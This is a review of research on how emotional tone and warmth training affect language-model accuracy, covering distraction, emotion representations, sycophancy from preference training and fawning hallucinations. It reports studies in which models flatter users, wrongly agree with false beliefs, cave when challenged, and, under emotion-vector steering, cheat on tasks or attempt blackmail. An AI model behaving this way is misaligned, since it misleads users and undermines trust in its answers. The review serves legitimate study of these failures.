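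Studies of conversations need a similar control, because people often reveal their feelings over several messages. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) compares a neutral conversation with a distressed one that has the same facts and number of turns. It measures whether models endorse a user's premature decisions, so it can't show whether distress makes factual answers less accurate, but the same design could be used to test that.

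### Representations of emotion inside models

Two studies from 2026 found that models distinguish emotional text from other text, which they must do for emotion to have an effect of its own.

Dokme and colleagues compared the final-layer activations of four small models for each version of a problem. The emotional versions moved the activations three to four times as far from those of the original as the neutralised and paraphrased versions did. A simple classifier could identify the emotional versions from the activations almost perfectly. Disgust and fear produced the largest shifts and the largest drops in accuracy, but this is a correlation across six emotions, and the shifts could just reflect how much the wording had changed.

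In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) changed a model's internal activity directly. They first had the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions, which left a pattern characteristic of that emotion.

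The patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, the patterns changed with the dose, although the rest of the sentence stayed the same. A neutrally worded medical question can therefore activate a model's representation of fear. This may help explain why unpleasant content did as much harm as emotional wording in Dokme and colleagues' test.

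Sofroniew and colleagues then added these patterns to the model's activity while it processed descriptions of possible tasks. The "blissful" pattern raised the model's preference for a task by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is also used for chess ratings, and the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. The patterns also affected how often the model flattered users, cheated on tasks or attempted blackmail. The researchers stress that these results don't imply that the model feels anything.

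Sofroniew and colleagues changed the internal patterns but measured preferences and misconduct, not factual accuracy. Dokme and colleagues measured accuracy without changing the patterns. Researchers would learn more by combining the two methods. They could add the "afraid" pattern while a model answers an unchanged factual question, then repeat the test with an unrelated pattern of equal strength. If only the "afraid" pattern caused mistakes, the wording of the question could not explain them.

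An emotional message may change the kind of reply a model is about to give, and one of Anthropic's observations fits this explanation better than distraction. The researchers measured patterns in the model just before it replied to twelve emotional messages, on subjects ranging from a child's first steps to a burglary in progress. All twelve activated the "loving" pattern, which the researchers connect with a tendency to reply empathetically.

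### The theory of reasoning modes

Dobariya and Kumar propose the most detailed account of a change of mode. They suggest that tone sets how much effort a model puts into an answer, with rude prompts triggering longer hidden reasoning and neutral ones getting a quick answer with little reasoning. They also suggest that politeness makes processing more efficient, flattery makes the model favour agreement over truth, and threats divert effort to safety checks.

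The theory fits their accuracy figures only because it treats each model differently. Under the theory, threats trigger deeper reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash, where accuracy rose slightly, and safety checks in ChatGPT-5-nano, where it fell sharply, while ChatGPT-4o, whose accuracy hardly changed, is largely insensitive to tone. Dobariya and Kumar assigned these modes after seeing the results, so those results can't test the theory. They describe the modes as speculative and say that the closed design of commercial models makes the theory hard to check.

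Their only direct evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's response times varied by as much as 40% between tones. They call this initial testing and don't report which tones were slower or how many replies they timed. Response times also depend on how busy Google's servers are, so the variation could have nothing to do with the prompt.

Even a real difference in response time wouldn't show that the model had changed modes. Lee and colleagues' distractors also made models reason for longer and answer less accurately, so a slow reply could be a sign of distraction. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answers without hidden reasoning by default, and Dobariya and Kumar report using default settings. If hidden reasoning was off, tone can't have changed the amount of it.

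Gemini 2.5 models send each token to only some parts of the network, which saves computation. The model routes each token separately, so the routing doesn't select quick or careful reasoning for a whole answer.

The token counts in Kumar and Dobariya's follow-up are better evidence, and they don't match the theory. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote its longest replies to polite prompts, although the theory associates politeness with efficiency. Its replies to rude prompts were longer and less accurate than its replies to neutral ones.

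A simpler explanation, that emotional prompts make models answer more cautiously, has more support. Shi and colleagues suggest that such prompts can activate "a more careful response mode", and their small Llama model's referrals to crisis support are an example. This explanation doesn't require a hidden switch, and researchers can test it by counting refusals, referrals and non-committal answers separately from wrong ones.

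### Recall, arithmetic and medical questions

The three versions predict different results for different kinds of question:

| Question | Simple distraction | Emotional distraction | Change of mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of a fact | Small loss, equal for neutral text | Larger loss than from neutral text | Little change unless the model avoids the question |
| Arithmetic | Loss mainly when the added text resembles the problem | Loss that grows with the emotion | Gain from longer reasoning, loss from hurried reasoning |
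| Medical advice | Loss when the added text resembles symptoms | Larger loss from fear or disgust | More caution and fewer direct answers |

The measured changes in recall are small. Shi and colleagues mostly found slight losses, and *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* reports changes of about 2% or less. Neither study added neutral text of the same length, so the losses could come from the extra text itself or from its emotional content. Dokme and colleagues did include neutral paraphrases, and their multiple-choice science questions depend partly on recall. Emotional wording lowered the twelve smaller, openly available models' scores on these questions by an average of 6.2 points, compared with 5.1 on school mathematics and 2.9 on easier arithmetic. Emotional wording can therefore lower scores even when a question doesn't need a long calculation.

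The effect of emotion on arithmetic accuracy depends on where the emotion appears in the prompt. Adding a separate emotional sentence had a tiny effect, which is consistent with simple distraction by text that contains no usable numbers. Emotional wording throughout the problem reduced accuracy more, and the losses grew with the strength of the emotion, which is consistent with the emotion itself distracting the model.

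Hurried reasoning doesn't explain those losses well. When Dokme and colleagues told the same twelve models to work step by step, the average loss on school mathematics shrank only from 5.1 to 4.2 points. Stopping too early also accounted for a smaller share of the mistakes on emotional problems (8.6%) than on neutral paraphrases (13.8%).

Telling models to ignore the emotion didn't reliably help either. When Dokme and colleagues tried this with eight models, the loss shrank in two, stayed the same in one and grew in five. It almost disappeared in Mistral Small 24B, falling from 2.3 points to 0.1, but doubled in Qwen 2.5 3B, from 2.4 to 4.9. Lee and colleagues also found that instructions didn't reliably counter ordinary distractors. The distraction may affect how a model processes the problem before any instruction can correct it, or the instruction may itself be more irrelevant text.

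Medical questions give the clearest sign that emotional tone changes how a model responds. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, emotional sentences hardly changed accuracy on multiple-choice exams. Shi and colleagues found a large loss of accuracy, but on written answers, where a model has much more room to avoid the question.

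## Pleasing the user and training for warmth

A third explanation for the effect of tone is that models have learned to please users at the expense of the truth, a tendency known as sycophancy. An upset user may be hoping for comfort as well as an answer, and a friendly one may be hoping for agreement. Sycophantic mistakes should support what the user believes or make the user feel better, whereas distraction should cause mistakes of every kind.

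### How training can reward agreement

Developers usually train chatbots partly on human approval. People compare pairs of replies and choose the better one, and developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that this model gives its replies high scores. If people tend to choose replies that agree with the user, this process trains the chatbot to agree.

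Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this tendency in 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset that Anthropic had collected for such training. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful or more empathetic. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices:

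P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ wᵢfᵢ))

Here fᵢ is 1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and wᵢ is the feature's weight. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most influential features, and people also favoured truthful replies. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, which would shift an even choice to at most about 56 to 44.

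Preference models can score a well-argued falsehood above the truth. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions, comparing replies that agreed with the user to replies that corrected the mistake. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still won 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts.

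Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with this preference model. However, Claude 2 was already sycophantic before that training, so human approval can't be the only cause.

A newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker and less consistent preference for agreement across three datasets. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which used annotators from five countries.

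Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. But when users made invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So whether people prefer answers that wrongly agree with the user seems to depend on which people developers ask and how they ask them.

Developers also use language models to grade replies, and their grading instructions can accidentally reward agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write instructions for 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model using each set of instructions. The trained models wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured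 the opposite values. The researchers chose these 20 values because they seemed likely to increase wrongful agreement. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

### Feelings and false beliefs

A user can express a feeling without claiming anything false. SycophancyEval, the set of tests that Sharma and colleagues built, is the source of the question about the missing element in sodium bicarbonate, which is hydrogen. A user could add several things to the question:

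| What the user adds | How a model could please the user |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Give the correct answer |
| "I'm feeling really low today." | Offer sympathy, which doesn't conflict with the correct answer |
| "I think the answer is Nitrogen, but I'm really not sure." | Agree on nitrogen, which is false |
| "I'm feeling really low today, and I bet it's nitrogen." | Offer sympathy and agree on nitrogen |

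Only the last two messages, like a loaded question, contain a false belief that the model could accept.

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants with user messages that express little emotion. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, all five became less accurate. The drop was largest for Llama 2, at up to 27%, and smallest for GPT-4. When the user questioned a correct answer by replying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

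Those assistants are now very old, and newer models vary widely in how often they wrongly agree with users. In tests of 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found rates from 0.2% to 48%. The average was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Angry users may often seem closed to disagreement, but the study didn't isolate the effect of anger.

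Patel and colleagues found that adding emotional sentences hardly changed accuracy on questions that already contained a wrong suggestion. They also asked GPT-4o mini for feedback on arguments, mathematics solutions and poems, with and without an emotional sentence, then prompted the model to choose the more positive of the two replies. A score of 0.5 means emotion made no difference, and a higher score means it made the feedback more positive.

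The scores were 0.62 for arguments, 0.73 for mathematics and 0.61 for poems when GPT-4o mini itself wrote the encouraging sentences, and 0.53, 0.48 and 0.39 when people wrote them. Patel and colleagues conclude that positive emotion makes the model more sycophantic, but the results with human-written sentences don't clearly support this.

Insecure sentences lowered all six scores, to between 0.22 and 0.43. If the model had learned to comfort unhappy users, its feedback to insecure users should have become more positive. More positive feedback also isn't necessarily less accurate, since some of the work may have deserved praise.

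### "Fawning" hallucinations

In *Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Shangguan, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied false replies that agree with a misleading view in the prompt. Before each TruthfulQA question, they placed a wrong answer, such as the claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach. Mistral 7B then ranked the best answer first on 40.1% of questions, down from 52.1%. Two Llama 2 models dropped by about 7 and 8 percentage points.

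They also asked six models whether film reviews were positive or negative. When the user added "I'm pretty sure it's positive" to a negative review, or the reverse, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 36.0%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model must often have followed the user's claim. The much larger Llama 3 70B fell only from 94.9% to 94.2%. Invented details about the review lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy more, to 87.3%.

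To reduce these errors, Shangguan and colleagues had the model rewrite the prompt neutrally and then score each possible next token under both versions:

final score = 2 × score with neutral prompt − score with misleading prompt

Subtracting the second score makes the model less likely to choose tokens whose scores the misleading claim had raised. On TruthfulQA, this raised Mistral's result to 57.5%, higher than with no misleading claim. Part of that gain may be artificial, because the subtraction penalises an answer the researchers already knew was wrong.

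Most of the benefit seems to come from the neutral rewriting. On Yelp reviews with invented details, Llama 2 7B scored 57.1% with the misleading prompt, 75.6% with the neutral version alone and 76.7% with the full method. The prompts used to test "fawning" contained false claims but no feelings, so the results can explain errors on emotional prompts only when the user also says something false.

### Training models to be warm

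More direct evidence on feelings comes from models that researchers trained to be warmer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reported that this training increased errors, especially when users were sad. They published a revised version in *Nature* in 2026, titled *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

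The researchers started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their meaning and accuracy. The researchers then trained five models to write such replies: Llama 8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o.

The study compared each warm model with its original on 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, and on 125 prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which must refer to particular models or conditions, since all of these averages are below 10.

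Ibrahim and colleagues then added personal context, a false belief, or both to the prompts. The personal context was a sentence about the user's feelings, their relationship with the model, or the stakes. In one example, the user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The warm model responds with sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat, while the original model corrects the user. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

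| Added to the question | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Any of three emotions | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap about as much as a false belief did, even though the sad user had said nothing false. Anger and happiness had no significant effect, so simple distraction is an unlikely cause. This fits the idea that warm models put comforting the user ahead of accuracy. However, admiration narrowed the gap, unlike in the test where flattering phrases lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's accuracy by 10 points.

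These figures compare two versions of a model, so they don't measure how much sadness changes the accuracy of an ordinary chatbot. The gap between the versions can widen because the warm model gets worse, the original gets better, or both. The size of the reported increase also depends on the baseline. The 2025 version of the paper described the 11.9 points for sadness as nearly double the 6.8 points for plain questions, while the *Nature* version describes it as a 60% increase over 7.4 points.

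Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other causes. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics tests, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but controlling for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

For the most important check, models were trained on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The 2025 version reported this test for Qwen 32B and Llama 70B, and the *Nature* version added GPT-4o. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 points below. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

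### The same conversations without added warmth

Shi and colleagues argue that the training conversations caused much of the drop in test performance. A model that learns to imitate long chats with ChatGPT may get worse at answering short test questions, even if nobody changes the tone of the chats. This mismatch between training and test data is called distribution shift.

To test this, they rebuilt the dataset from the same public source and expanded it to 15,870 conversations. They trained one version of each model on the original ChatGPT replies and another on warm rewrites of those replies. The table shows each version's change, in percentage points, from the model before this training.

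| Test | Llama 8B, original replies | Llama 8B, warm | Qwen3 8B, original replies | Qwen3 8B, warm | DeepSeek 8B, original replies | DeepSeek 8B, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| GSM8K | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |

Training on the original replies often reduced accuracy at least as much as training on the warm ones. Averaged over the three models, the two versions scored within about 1.5 points of each other on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. Warmth may still have reduced accuracy in some cases, since the warm Llama and Qwen3 models scored 4 points lower on TriviaQA than the versions trained on original replies.

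This control is also imperfect because only the warm replies had been rewritten, and the rewriting may have improved them in ways unrelated to warmth. That could explain why warm training harmed Llama's mathematics so much less.

The results don't necessarily conflict with those of Ibrahim and colleagues, who ran the cold control only on larger models. Training on these conversations may damage a model with 8 billion parameters and leave a larger one mostly unharmed. Both teams trained Llama 3.1 8B, but Ibrahim and colleagues didn't make a cold version of it, so the extra errors in their warm version could have come from the conversations rather than from the warmth.

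The tests differed too. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked for written replies, which sympathy is more likely to affect.

### Telling a model to be warm

Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three models to be warmer without training them further, which rules out the training data as the cause of any loss in accuracy. The losses were smaller and less consistent than those from training for warmth. But when the user stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and up to 12 for Llama 70B.

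Shi and colleagues compared eight instructions on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows five of them. "Always warm", taken from Ibrahim and colleagues, tells the model to write like the user's closest friend. "Selective empathy" asks for warmth on emotional subjects and directness on factual ones. GPT-4o scored empathy from 1 to 5, using answers to a separate set of counselling questions.

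| Instruction | GPT-4o mini: TriviaQA | GPT-4o mini: TruthfulQA | GPT-4o mini: empathy | Llama: TriviaQA | Llama: TruthfulQA | Llama: empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and unemotional | 73.2% | 82.0% | 3.67 | 66.4% | 74.3% | 3.47 |
| Extreme empathy | 72.0% | 81.1% | 4.73 | 70.2% | 67.7% | 4.69 |
| Always warm | 62.0% | 80.9% | 4.34 | 69.2% | 57.9% | 4.67 |
| Selective empathy | 74.6% | 83.3% | 3.35 | 69.6% | 79.5% | 3.64 |
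| Accuracy first, then warmth | 73.0% | 85.3% | 3.79 | 68.0% | 79.9% | 3.78 |

The always-warm instruction cut GPT-4o mini's TriviaQA score from 73.2% to 62.0%. Warmth itself may not have caused the drop, because the extreme-empathy instruction produced more empathetic replies but lowered the score by only 1.2 points. TriviaQA was scored by exact match, which could count a correct answer as wrong if it was worded differently. The always-warm instruction requires a casual, chatty style, which would make such mismatches more likely.

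The selective empathy instruction avoided the loss, but partly by making GPT-4o mini less warm. The model scored lower on empathy than it did with the direct and unemotional instruction. The accuracy-first instruction is better evidence that a model can be both warm and accurate, since it slightly raised empathy in both models without a meaningful loss on either test. Both instructions include a direction to correct wrong beliefs, which may explain some of the higher TruthfulQA scores.

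Llama's results support Ibrahim and colleagues more than the title of Shi and colleagues' paper suggests. The always-warm instruction lowered Llama's TruthfulQA score by 16 points, its MedQA score from 55.0% to 42.6%, and its score on written medical questions from 43.4% to 21.7%. A judge model graded the written answers on medical meaning, so exact wording can't explain the drop on those questions. None of the three drops can be due to distribution shift, because the model received no new training.

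Warmth doesn't harm every skill, even in Llama. The same instruction greatly improved Llama's mathematics, but GPT-4o mini's score fell from 91.5% to 84.6%.

### Choosing the tone by task

Shi and colleagues also tried training on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone depended on the task: direct for mathematics and logic, firm for correcting users, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

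This time, always-warm training did little harm to factual accuracy. All three models stayed within 3 points of their original scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. The training data included questions from MedQA's training set, which may have hidden a loss on that test, but it included none from TriviaQA or TruthfulQA. This is the best evidence that warmth training doesn't have to make a model less accurate.

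Matching the tone to the task produced no higher scores than always-warm training on TruthfulQA or MedQA in any of the three models. On TriviaQA, it produced higher scores with Llama and Qwen3 and lower scores with DeepSeek.

Training with tone matched to the task did much better than always-warm training on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Always-warm training lowered honesty by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen3 and 13 in DeepSeek. Matched training lowered it by 8 points in Llama and 6 in DeepSeek, and raised it by 20 in Qwen3. The firm examples taught the models to correct users, so the advantage may come from the content of those replies as well as their tone.

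In a preliminary experiment, Shi and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5 7B mainly for empathy instead of training it to imitate warm replies. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its TriviaQA and MASK scores each fell by about 6 points. Its TruthfulQA and mathematics scores stayed the same. They ran the experiment only once and did not train a comparison model for something other than empathy.

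### What remains of the claim about warmth

The claim that warmth can reduce accuracy still stands, but the loss isn't inevitable and its size is uncertain. In small models, much of the loss that Ibrahim and colleagues attributed to warmth could come from the training conversations instead. In larger models, their comparison of warm and cold training is still good evidence against that explanation, because Shi and colleagues trained no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

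Comparing warm models with cold ones can exaggerate how much training for warmth reduces accuracy if training for directness improves it, as it seems to have done slightly for Llama 70B. However, the warm models also did worse than the original models, which had neither kind of training, so any such improvement can't explain the whole gap between warm and cold models.

The finding about sadness is less secure. Shi and colleagues didn't repeat that test on the larger models. When they added emotional sentences to TriviaQA questions, their small warm models lost about as much accuracy as the original models, or less. Ibrahim and colleagues also caution that messages combining personal feelings with factual questions may be fairly rare in practice.

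For an ordinary chatbot, a false belief in the prompt is a much better established cause of error than a feeling. A model can comfort a sad user and still get the chemistry of sodium bicarbonate right. To test whether warmth training makes errors about that chemistry more likely, researchers could train separate copies of a large model on the original, cold and warm versions of the same replies. They could then ask each copy the sodium bicarbonate question with and without the user's sadness, and with and without the false belief about nitrogen.
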